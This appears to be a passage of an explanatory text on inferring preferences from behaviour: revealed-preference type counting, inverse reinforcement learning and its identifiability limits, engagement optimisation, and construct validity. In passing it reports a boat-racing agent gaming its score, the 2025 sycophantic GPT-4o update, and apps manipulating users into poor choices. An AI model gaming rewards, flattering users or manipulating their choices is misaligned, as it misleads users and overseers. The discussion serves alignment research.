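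The analyst pools several people's purchases and tests them as if one shopper had made them all. If the pooled purchases satisfy GARP (no chain of choices contradicts itself), Afriat's theorem guarantees that a single utility function can explain them all, so these people can count as one *type*. The analyst wants to divide the sample into as few types as possible.

### Four shoppers, two types

Four invented shoppers each buy fruit once.

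| Shopper | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket | Spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | 5 |
| Boris | 2 | 1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | 5 |
| Clara | 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | 10 |
| David | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | 10 |

Anna and Boris could each have bought the other's basket for 4. One person who made both purchases would have contradicted herself, so Anna and Boris need different utility functions. Clara and David conflict in the same way, since each could have bought the other's basket for 8. All the other pairs are compatible, because the shopper with 5 to spend could not afford the basket of the one with 10. The smallest possible number of types is therefore two.

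Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, turns this into a graph-colouring problem. The analyst draws a dot for each person and a line between any two people whose choices together violate WARP, the axiom that rules out direct contradictions. She then colours the dots so that joined dots have different colours. The smallest number of colours needed is the graph's *chromatic number*, which Cosaert shows is also the smallest number of groups needed to avoid a WARP violation within any group. The four shoppers' graph has two separate lines, so two colours are enough.

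Finding the chromatic number of a large graph can take a very long time, but an analyst can often put bounds on it. At least four types are needed if four people all conflict with one another, and five are enough if she can divide everyone into five consistent groups.

Cherchye, Saelens and Tuncer (2024) point out in *From unobserved to observed preference heterogeneity* that WARP is sufficient for this purpose only when there are two goods. With three goods, every pair of people in a group can be compatible even though no single utility function explains the whole group's choices. Suppose three more shoppers each spend 2 on a single piece of fruit.

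| Shopper | Buys | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Price of a plum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emil | Apple | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Freya | Pear | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gita | Plum | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Emil chose an apple over a pear, Freya chose a pear over a plum, and Gita chose a plum over an apple. No two of them contradict each other, so Cosaert's graph has no lines and needs only one colour. But the three choices together form a cycle, so GARP requires two types.

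### Are there only four or five kinds of people?

Crawford and Pendakur found that four or five types could explain every choice in a survey dataset with 500 observations. They call this remarkably few for a sample of that size. (Castillo and Freer, in *Revealed Differences*, describe the data as Danish dairy purchases and give the result as up to 12 types, which doesn't match Crawford and Pendakur's own summary.)

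Four or five is the minimum number of types needed to explain the data, so the population may contain more kinds of people. Differences in taste can show up only where budgets cross, as they do for Anna and Boris, whose purchases reveal conflicting tastes. If Boris had been twice as rich and had bought twice as much of everything, he would have made the same purchase as David, and he and Anna could have shared a type. In a sample where no budgets crossed, everyone would fit into one type, even if their tastes differed.

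Castillo and Freer show how much it matters whether each person's choices are kept together. They used an experiment in which 1,182 Dutch people each divided 25 budgets between two risky assets. Eleven types were enough when they treated all 29,550 choices as if each came from a different person, but they counted 131 types when they kept each person's 25 choices together. The largest of the 131 had 20 members.

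The two counts also use different rules, so the extra data may not explain the whole increase. Many participants would have failed GARP on their own, so they could not belong to any consistent group. Castillo and Freer therefore call two people *revealed different* if their pooled choices are less consistent than either person's alone. For example, two people with CCEIs (efficiency scores for consistency) of 0.95 and 0.90 are revealed different if their pooled choices score 0.85, but not if they score 0.90.

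This rule can also produce too many types. Adding choices can only lower a CCEI or leave it unchanged, so pooling two careless people with identical tastes may give a lower score than either has alone. Castillo and Freer allow for a margin of error, but a margin wide enough to avoid ever separating people with identical tastes may also group people whose tastes differ. When they measured consistency with the money pump index, they found 101 types. So neither 11 nor 131 is a good estimate of how many kinds of people there are.

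Like the result of any consistency test, the number of types also needs to be compared with what random choice would produce. If people who chose at random from the same budgets also fitted into five types, finding five among real shoppers would be very weak evidence about their tastes.

### More than one way to divide people

Even when the smallest number of types is clear, who belongs to which may not be. The four shoppers can form two types in two ways:

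- Anna with Clara, and Boris with David
- Anna with David, and Boris with Clara.

The two divisions are equally consistent, although the first looks more natural because Anna and Clara both buy two pears for every apple. In the second, Anna and David could share a utility function under which a person with more money buys more apples and the same number of pears. A developer predicting what Anna would buy with 10 to spend would expect more pears under the first division than under the second.

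Castillo and Freer give a simpler case. If b and c conflict and a conflicts with nobody, a can join either of them. Someone who has made few informative choices will often be in this position, so her label will depend on the software. Cosaert assigns people to groups using cluster analysis, which groups similar cases. This gives a definite answer by adding a standard of similarity that isn't part of revealed preference theory.

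Sharing a type doesn't guarantee that people have similar tastes, either. Surana (2025), in *How different are we?*, measures the difference between two people by the normalised *Kemeny distance*, the share of pairs of options that they rank in opposite orders. Suppose two app users have each revealed only that they prefer football to the election report, and a recipe is the third option. Their rankings may be identical, which gives a distance of 0. But if one ranks the recipe first and the other ranks it last, they disagree about two of the three pairs, which gives a distance of about 0.67.

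A method that looks for the fewest types in effect assumes the lower bound. Surana calculates both bounds and uses them to group American households with similar preferences. Her groups predicted out-of-sample spending significantly more accurately than groups based on observed attributes. This accuracy is better evidence of a useful grouping than a small number of types would be.

### How often two people share a group

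Another response to arbitrary labels is to divide people many times. The analyst can take a subsample of the choices, divide people into groups that satisfy GARP, and repeat this with other subsamples. The analyst then scores each pair of people by how often they end up in the same group, which gives a scale instead of a yes-or-no answer.

Emil, Freya and Gita show why such scores can be much lower than pairwise tests would suggest. Every pair is compatible, so their average pairwise compatibility is 1, but only two of them can share a group at a time. If the analyst chooses at random among the three ways of dividing them into two groups, each pair is together a third of the time, which is about 0.67 below their pairwise compatibility. An analyst who compared them two at a time would find no differences in taste, because the conflict appears only when all three are together.

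A type that includes many people in a short log may also have to be split as the log gets longer, even if nobody's tastes change. Anna and David can share a type based on one purchase each. But if Anna later had 10 to spend at the same prices and bought Clara's basket, that purchase would conflict with David's, so they could no longer share a type.

The scores for individual pairs depend on the rule used to form the groups. Suppose a program always adds Emil, Freya and Gita in alphabetical order and starts a new group only when it has to. It will put Emil and Freya together every time and leave Gita alone. Emil and Freya's pair then scores 1 and Gita's two pairs score 0, instead of a third each, although the average is still a third. A developer who saw Gita's zeros might think she had unusual tastes, but she gets them only because the program adds her last.

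### Do age, gender or income explain the types?

Developers often know something about their users besides their choices, and might want to know whether it accounts for the types. Cherchye and colleagues split the sample by a characteristic, count the smallest number of types within each part, and add these numbers up. They then divide by the smallest number for the whole sample:

κ = (sum of types within each part) / (types in the whole sample).

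A ratio of 1 means that splitting people by the characteristic adds no types, so the characteristic describes the differences well. The highest possible ratio is the number of parts. Splitting the four shoppers by how much they spend puts Anna and Boris in one part and Clara and David in the other. Each part needs two types, so the ratio is (2 + 2) / 2 = 2. This is the maximum for two parts, so spending explains none of the differences.

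Now suppose that Anna and Clara live in one town and Boris and David in another. The two shoppers in each town faced the same prices, so their budget lines never crossed and their choices could not have conflicted. Each town would need only one type whatever its shoppers bought, so the ratio of (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 is not evidence that the town explains their choices.

Cherchye and colleagues propose a permutation test, in which an analyst shuffles the characteristic among people and sees how the result changes. In a large sample, this would not solve the problem with towns, because shuffling mixes people who faced different prices and so creates conflicts that can't occur within the real towns. An experimenter can avoid the problem by assigning budgets independently of the characteristic. A shop or an app usually can't do this once people have made their choices, and an app that shows different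 menus to younger and older users could make age seem to explain taste.

### Compared with statistical mixtures

The two approaches make different assumptions and give different results.

| | Revealed preference partition | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|
| Form of preferences | Any increasing utility function | A formula that the analyst chooses |
| Error | None in the basic version | Allowed, with an assumed distribution |
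| Stability | All of a person's choices must fit one ranking | Usually, fixed groups and fixed probabilities within them |
| Result | The fewest types and one possible assignment | Group sizes, behaviour and membership probabilities |

The partition's main advantage is that it doesn't require choosing a formula. A mixture of normal curves can produce a group that doesn't exist when viewing times are skewed, and a partition avoids this error. But a partition is much more sensitive to wrong records. One mistaken price can create a conflict and add a type to a sample of thousands, whereas a mixture would usually treat the record as noise. Errors can also hide a conflict. If a cashier swapped Anna's quantities, she and Boris would appear to have bought the same basket. Surana describes 2019 work by Liang that looks for the fewest preferences while allowing for choice errors, though this requires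 adding a random utility model.

The stability assumption matters little if each person appears once, as in Cherchye and colleagues' method. With a longer record, someone whose tastes changed halfway through may violate GARP and fit no group. A mixture model would still assign her to the nearest group, perhaps with great confidence. An analyst can also partition a single record to find how many preference rankings are needed to explain it, which Surana notes economists have done since the 1950s. A log that needs two rankings could come from an account that Ines shares with her partner, or from one person whose tastes vary with her mood.

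Partitioning users, like fitting a mixture model, can't separate their tastes from the effects of layout without further data. If all users tap the top item, but half see football above the election report and the rest see the reverse, partitioning will divide them into two types.

Kitamura and Stoye (2016) test whether a population of consistent shoppers could have produced the choices in repeated surveys, even if each survey covers different people. The test does not assign people to types or restrict how their tastes differ. Suppose everyone has 5 to spend, at Anna's prices on Monday and at Boris's on Tuesday. On Monday, 60 per cent buy a basket that would have cost less than 5 on Tuesday. On Tuesday, 60 per cent buy one that would have cost less than 5 on Monday. A consistent shopper could do either of these things but not both, so the two shares should add up to at most 100 per cent.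 They add up to 120, so if tastes were the same on both days, at least 20 per cent of the population must be inconsistent.

If the shares had added up to 80 per cent, consistent shoppers could have produced them, but the analyst still wouldn't know what all those shoppers preferred. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) shows that surveys of different people with varying budgets generally give only a range for the share of the population with each preference ranking. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2026) finds that an analyst who sees only aggregate choices can identify hidden types if and only if the types behave differently enough. A log that links each person's choices provides more information than such totals, but the analyst can tell people with different tastes apart only if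 they face menus on which those tastes would lead them to choose differently.

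## Turning inferred preferences into an AI system's objective

Even if an app has an accurate log of what Ines chose and the menus she chose from, a system that acts for her still needs a reward function, which gives it a number to maximise. Developers can write one by hand, but it is easy to get wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a system that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. It never finished the course because a bug let it get a high score by crashing round in circles. The alternative is to infer the reward function from what people do.

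### Working backwards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) searches for a reward function that would make observed behaviour optimal, or nearly so. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Unlike a test on separate menus, IRL can handle decisions that affect later ones. The analyst needs the person's *policy* (what she does in each situation), her discount factor and a model of how her actions change the situation.

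Suppose Ines spends each evening on either the football page or the news page of her app, and always chooses football. Let f be her reward for an evening of football and n her reward for an evening of news. Switching to news for one evening would give her n instead of f, so her policy is optimal whenever f is at least as large as n. Rewards of 1 for football and 0 for news fit her choices, and so do 100 and 99. Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit, because if she gains nothing from either page, she loses nothing by always choosing football.

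The same thing happens in larger problems. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives the standard conditions in terms of costs. In terms of rewards they are

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward in each situation, and γ is the discount factor. P* contains the probabilities of moving between situations under the observed policy, and Pₐ contains those probabilities if the person takes action a instead. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward she can expect from each starting situation, so the condition means that no single departure from her policy would leave her better off. A reward of zero in every situation always satisfies the condition, because both sides are then zero.

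Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 and recognised that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Early methods picked the reward function under which the observed policy outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward function that is zero everywhere, but only because the analyst chose to prefer wide margins.

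Most later methods assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose according to the logit formula, applied to the long-run value of each action. If Ines chooses football nine evenings in ten, this model implies that football is worth about 2.2 units more to her than news (the natural logarithm of 9), with the noise level set to 1. Zero rewards no longer fit, because they would predict an even split. But the estimate depends on the model being right about how she makes mistakes.

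### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all her skill and biases. If an analyst makes no assumption about how well people choose, three very different combinations of planner and reward function could each explain why Ines taps football every time.

| What Ines wants | How she chooses | What would serve her |
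|---|---|---|
| Football | She always picks what she likes most | More football |
| To avoid football | She always picks what she likes least | No football |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed rule, "tap football" | It makes no difference |

More data can't separate these explanations, because they predict the same taps on every possible menu. The following argument is that choosing the simplest explanation can't separate them either.

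1. Behaviour results from a reward function and a planner together, and an analyst observes only the behaviour.
2. For any reward function at all, some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour will do.
3. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.
4. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.
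5. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
6. Empty explanations are hardly longer than that. A program can describe what Ines does and add "all rewards are zero", or "the reward is 1 for doing what she does".
7. An accurate account of what a person wants and where she goes wrong contains much more information, so its program is longer.
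8. Simplicity therefore favours the empty explanations.

Ines may want to be an informed voter, enjoy football somewhat and give in to it when she is tired, but no row in the table describes this combination.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove steps 2 and 3 in a couple of lines. Steps 5 and 6 depend on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the accurate account. The proof holds for languages in which short programs can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign.

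Step 7 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that a full account of a bias has to explain its size, for example why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. These points suggest that judging a person's rationality takes information that their behaviour doesn't contain, but they don't rule out a short theory that nobody has found yet.

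Even if step 7 is false, we can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from what she wants to avoid. Any explanation of her behaviour has a counterpart in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner treats rewards in the opposite way, so the behaviour is the same. For example, Ines might love football, or she might hate it and always choose badly. The programs for these two explanations differ by little more than two minus signs, so they are about equally simple.

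A system that picked the wrong explanation of people's behaviour could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that if a system has no information about the true reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

### Three replies

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. In their view, people can't have learned these assumptions from observing behaviour alone, which is a case of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows purely from statements about what is.

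Hardly anybody would object to assuming that Ines wants something and usually does better than chance at getting it, and this assumption rules out the last two rows of the table. But reasonable people could disagree about whether her taps at nine in the evening should count for more or less than the request she made the day before to see election news.

A second reply is to build known biases into the choice model, as Evans and colleagues did for people who hold false beliefs or overvalue the present. Suppose Ines skips the election report, which would take 4 units of effort to read tonight and bring a benefit tomorrow. An analyst who thinks she weighs both days equally will infer that the benefit is below 4. If she actually gives half weight to anything that isn't immediate, her choice shows only that the benefit is below 8. If she had also chosen a day earlier to read the report, when both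 the effort and the benefit lay in the future, the benefit must be above 4. With the right bias in the model, the two choices are consistent and place the benefit between 4 and 8.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try to learn people's decision rules from their choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. In their models, a person first edits each fact, for instance by treating the number of dependents as "none" or "some", and then combines the edited facts, perhaps by counting how many favour each patient. These models predicted choices at least as well as earlier ones.

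But we can't tell from a decision rule why a person uses it. Someone who ignores the difference between one dependent and three may be saving effort, in which case a helpful system should take the number into account. Or she may believe that all parents deserve equal treatment, and then the system should ignore the number too. The same model fits both cases, even though the rule is part of her planner in the first and part of her values in the second.

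A third reply is to watch people in designed settings where the analyst already knows what they are trying to achieve. An analyst could pay Ines for completing a task, measure how her choices fall short, and use those errors to interpret her log. This avoids inferring rewards and mistakes from the same data, but it assumes that she makes the same kinds of mistakes in both settings. There is reason to doubt that, because the shoppers' consistency in an experiment did not predict their consistency in the supermarket. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn a choice model and a reward function in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

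### How wrong can the choice model be?

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses mathematically which errors a model can contain and still be guaranteed, given unlimited data, to produce a good enough reward function. One standard for "good enough" is that the reward function identifies the best policies, and a stricter one is that it ranks all policies correctly.

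| Assumed choice model | Errors it tolerates if the aim is to find the best policies | Errors it tolerates if the aim is to rank all policies |
|---|---|---|
| People choose perfectly | None | None |
| People are Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as the best action is always the likeliest | Only a wrong noise level |

A wrong noise level is harmless because, as in any logit model, it only stretches or shrinks the inferred utilities and leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose that Ines likes football most, then the election report, then the recipe, but taps football 60 per cent of the time, the election report 15 per cent and the recipe 25 per cent because the recipe has a nicer picture. The analyst will still identify football as her favourite but will rank the other two wrongly. If she mostly taps whatever comes first, even when she would prefer something further down, the analyst has no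 guarantee of identifying even her favourite.

The most damaging errors concern the discount factor and the way actions change the situation. Suppose an analyst thinks Ines gives tomorrow 0.9 times the weight of today. The analyst could take any reward function that fits her behaviour and add a bonus of 1,000 for opening the election report and a penalty of 1,111 the next day. The altered function would fit just as well, because 0.9 × 1,111 is about 1,000 and the two cancel out. But if a system maximises the altered function with a discount factor of 0.91, the report carries a net penalty of about 11, which could easily outweigh how much she likes it. With 0.89, it carries a net bonus of about 11. The bonus and penalty can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny difference in discount factors can reverse what the system does.

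A similar problem arises with a "surprise me" button that shows football or the election report with equal probability. If Ines can reach either item only through the button, her use of it depends only on their average reward. Rewards of 2 for football and 0 for the report average 1, as do rewards of −8 for football and 10 for the report. If the developer changes the button to show football 60 per cent of the time, the first pair averages 1.2 and the second −0.8. If the first pair is correct, a system that inferred the second would steer her away from a button she likes.

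Skalse and Abate prove that the three standard choice models (perfect choice, Boltzmann rationality and a related model based on entropy) have these weaknesses, and most new models probably will too. On their scale, where 1 is the largest possible error, even the slightest mistake in the discount factor or in the model of the environment makes it impossible to guarantee an error below 0.5. They note that researchers usually pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Wrong menus can be just as harmful, as in the example of the robot that misread a shopper's taste in peanuts.

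However, these worst-case results show only that a large error is possible, not how often it happens. An analyst could rule out implausible rewards in advance, such as a bonus of 1,000 followed by a penalty of 1,111, but that would add an assumption about what people want. Skalse and Abate also cite simulations by Chan and colleagues in which a more accurate choice model reduced the error in the inferred reward. A better choice model is still worth having in practice, but a nearly correct one may give rewards that are far from correct.

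Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can badly distort the inferred reward. Their proof concerns people who are almost indifferent between options. If Ines chooses football 501 times in 1,000, two wrong records can reverse her inferred preference. This seems only mildly worrying, since someone who is almost indifferent loses little from a mistake. Skalse and Abate suggest leaving rewards that make people almost indifferent out of the analysis.

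### Testing before inferring

Most IRL methods assume that the person is maximising something. Krishnamurthy combines IRL with revealed preference tests so that the analyst checks this assumption first. His main example is a drone that tests whether an enemy radar adapts intelligently. The drone's manoeuvres serve as prices and the radar's responses as purchases. If the responses satisfy GARP, the analyst can use Afriat's theorem to find the whole set of utility functions that explain them.

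The method excludes zero rewards because it requires utility to rise with every good. It also excludes the reversed explanation, in which the radar minimises its utility, because it assumes that the radar maximises it. Armstrong and Mindermann would call both assumptions, and they are easier to justify for a radar built for a purpose than for a tired person using a phone. The drone can also choose manoeuvres that make the test more powerful, which someone reading an old log can't do. Krishnamurthy also discusses how a radar could hide its goals by deliberately responding less well.

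Revealed preference data determine only the order of the options, so Krishnamurthy prefers a set of possible utility functions to a single best estimate. This matters when a system has to act under uncertainty. Suppose the recipe, the election report and football have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in one function and 0, 1 and 100 in another. Both functions rank the options the same way. But given a choice between the report for certain and an even chance of football or the recipe, a system that maximises average reward is indifferent under the first function and strongly prefers the gamble under the second. A developer who picks one of these functions has made an assumption about the strength of Ines's preferences that her choices don't support.

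### When more use means less benefit

Many platforms skip these methods and maximise engagement, such as the number of items people view. Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with an impulsive side and a forward-looking side to show exactly when this goes wrong. While the user is still interested, each item is worth v on average to her forward-looking side. W is what she could have gained by doing something else. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. The item also appeals to her impulsive side with probability p, in which case she automatically moves on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*.

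A session therefore has two parts. She first views items that she wants, 1/(1 − q) of them on average. Once she has had enough, her impulsive side keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding the two parts gives

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, she foresees this and doesn't open the app. The table shows what happens when v is 1.6 and W is 1.

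| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |

As a platform raises p, the moreishness of its content, sessions grow from five items to eight and then stop altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit. But an eight-item session could also come from more interesting content, in which case the user gains 4.8.

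Tempting content is sometimes also better content, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose v rises by 0.08 whenever p rises by 0.1. Her benefit then grows from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero when p reaches about 0.87, where she views more than 11 items. A platform would therefore help her by increasing engagement a little, but would eliminate her benefit by maximising it.

In this model, a user's return visits show only that her benefit isn't negative. The user who gains 4.8 and the one who gains nothing both keep coming back. The model also assumes that users can predict their average benefit accurately, but someone who underestimates how long she will scroll might return even though she ends up worse off. Finally, the model treats the preferences of a user's forward-looking side as her real ones.

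### Anchoring value in one trusted signal

If engagement is a poor measure of benefit, a platform could look for a signal it trusts more and use it to interpret the others. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried this on notifications that Twitter's algorithms sent to millions of users. They treat value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not. The objective is the probability that V is 1 given everything the user did. To estimate it, they assume how one behaviour, the *anchor*, relates to value. Their anchor is pressing the "See less often" button, which they assume users never do on a notification they value.

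As an invented example, suppose users value half of their notifications and press the button on 2 per cent of all notifications. Since they never press it on notifications they value, they must press it on 4 per cent of the rest. If they press it on 0.4 per cent of the notifications they reply to, then about one in ten of those was unwanted, so a reply means about a 90 per cent chance that the user valued the notification.

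This calculation assumes that replying doesn't affect how readily people press the button on something they don't want. That assumption fails for clicks, because people often need to open something to find out that they don't want it. Suppose users press the button on 3 per cent of the notifications they click. By the same arithmetic, 75 per cent of those notifications were unwanted. But users may press the button more readily after clicking. If they press it on 10 per cent of the unwanted notifications they click, only 30 per cent of the notifications they clicked were unwanted.

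Milli and colleagues encountered this problem with three days of real data. Before seeing any behaviour, they set the probability that a user valued a notification at 0.5, so an estimate below 0.5 counts as evidence that the user didn't value it.

| Behaviour | Probability of value, ignoring the effect of clicking or opening on button presses | Probability of value, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
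| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Followed a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The full model also picks up combinations of behaviours that a weighted sum would miss. Long use of the app after a notification is strong evidence of value if the notification brought the user into the app from the phone's home screen (0.91), but not if the user was already in the app (0.64).

The anchor has to meet three conditions. It must be related to value even after accounting for the user's other behaviours. It must come after those behaviours, so that pressing the button doesn't influence them. And once a user has pressed the button, knowing whether they first clicked or opened the notification must add no information about value. The second condition is plausible for a button that people use when they have finished with an item. The assumption that nobody presses it on something they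 value is more doubtful, because a user might like such notifications but want fewer of them.

Besides an anchor, the model needs an estimate of how clicking and opening relate to value. To get one, Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones that an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. They call this method rough and warn that if the algorithm had been maximising clicks, reasons unrelated to value might have led users to click its choices more often.

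The full model's sensible-looking figures are weak evidence that it is right, because Milli and colleagues chose the model partly for its plausibility. They added the effect of clicking and opening after a simpler model gave implausible results. They also considered using Twitter's "favourite" button as the anchor, but rejected it because people also press it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Using that button would have produced a different measure of value from the same log.

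### What happened on Twitter and ChatGPT

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how Twitter's engagement ranking changed the posts that people saw. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the algorithm had picked for each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of people's decisions about whom to follow.

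The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings vary.

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Political partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anxiety that the author expressed | +0.23 |
| Sadness that the author expressed | +0.22 |
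| Reader's view of political opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side afterwards | +0.08 |

Most of these effects are small, but the one for anger is fairly large for a change in ranking alone. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. Someone who looked only at time spent would conclude that users prefer the algorithm's choices, but when asked, users did not prefer the political tweets it had picked.

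Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the tweets that each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the reader's views. Ranking by what people ask for would therefore reduce one problem but might worsen another. The participants were online survey workers who rated tweets one at a time, so the study doesn't show how using such a timeline for months would affect people.

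Asking people for ratings can also go wrong. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published the following month, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

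OpenAI did not estimate how much the ratings contributed, so the case is weaker evidence than the Twitter audit, which had a comparison timeline. It is still a useful warning that ratings can mislead, even though pressing a thumbs-up button is deliberate and should avoid the problems of impulsive scrolling. People press the button right after reading an answer. Someone who asks whether to leave her job can tell immediately whether the reply was pleasant, but may not learn for a year whether the advice was good.

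### How the objective changes the log

Once a system maximises a signal, people's behaviour changes and the signal may no longer mean what it did when the developer chose it. Milli and colleagues give the example of watching a video on Twitter, which was presumably a better sign of interest before Twitter introduced autoplay.

Publishers adapt as well. Suppose people tap 1,000 articles a day and value 600 of them, so a developer counts each tap as 0.6 of a valued article. When the app starts ranking by taps, publishers write more enticing headlines, and people tap 2,000 articles but still value 600. Under the developer's rule, the new log counts as 1,200 valued articles, twice the true number, so it appears to prove that the ranking works.

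The people the system has served worst also drop out of the log. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users who would be harmed by very moreish content stop opening the app. If users differ in how easily they are tempted, those who remain can tolerate such content, and a system that learns from their sessions will infer that users like it. Habit adds to the problem, because an app that shows Ines football every evening may increase her taste for it.

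A system could raise its measured success by making people choose worse. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system manipulates someone when it pushes her into situations where she chooses very badly by her own reward function. An app that saved its most tempting clips for the time of night when Ines is most tired would fit that description. It would also get many taps, so a developer who couldn't tell her wants from her mistakes would count the change as an improvement.

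Regular updates solve part of the problem. Milli and colleagues point out that a platform can re-estimate their model whenever behaviour shifts, as long as the anchor and its relation to the other behaviours stay the same. But once the app maximises a measure that depends on "See less often", a designer can improve the figures by making that button harder to find. The platform can also keep showing a small share of items at random to record taps that the ranking didn't influence, although people's tastes and habits may still reflect everything else the app has shown them.

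## Validating inferred preferences before a system is trained on them

An app that maximises the wrong objective changes what people do, and logs of the new behaviour can then make the objective look right. Developers therefore need to check an inferred preference before training a system on it. Psychologists and other social scientists have long had a similar problem, because they also measure things they can't observe directly.

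### Construct validity

A *construct* is the unobservable thing that a measurement is meant to capture, such as a teacher's effectiveness or how much Ines wants to watch football. *Construct validity* is how well the measurement captures it. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies this idea to computer systems that make decisions about people. It treats validity as a matter of degree and has analysts support it with several kinds of evidence.

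An analyst usually starts with *reliability*, meaning that similar inputs give similar results, including at different times. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. But the thing being measured sometimes does change (adults get shorter as they age), so an unstable score doesn't always mean a bad measure.

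*Convergent validity* means that a measure agrees with other, already validated measures of the same construct. If the app infers that Ines loves football, she should probably say so when asked. Agreement between her taps and her viewing time would be weaker evidence, because the app's layout affects both. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, so its scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that counts arrests. That agreement wouldn't show that the scores accurately predict reoffending, because some arrests are false and some crimes lead to no arrest.

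*Discriminant validity* means that the measure doesn't pick up something other than what it is meant to measure. If users' football scores rise with the number of evenings on which the app put football at the top, the scores may partly measure the ranking. Even valid scores would show some correlation, since the app promotes what it predicts people will like. A more reliable check uses only screens that the app arranged at random.

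*Predictive validity* means the measure predicts related things that the analyst didn't use to build it. Someone who loves football should be more likely than other users to buy a match ticket, or to complain if the app drops the highlights.

Jacobs and Wallach also ask whether the results look plausible, whether the measure covers the whole construct and supports known hypotheses, and what happens when people use it. Plausibility is a weak test on its own, but much of the support for the anchored model of value on Twitter came from it.

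### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Developers usually test a model on log entries that they held back from training, which shows whether it has merely memorised its training data. But those entries come from people with the same habits, looking at screens that the same system ranked, so a model that mistakes a user's tendency to tap the top item for a love of football could still pass.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem *underspecification*. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines it by the number of models that fit the same data but make different predictions on other kinds of data.

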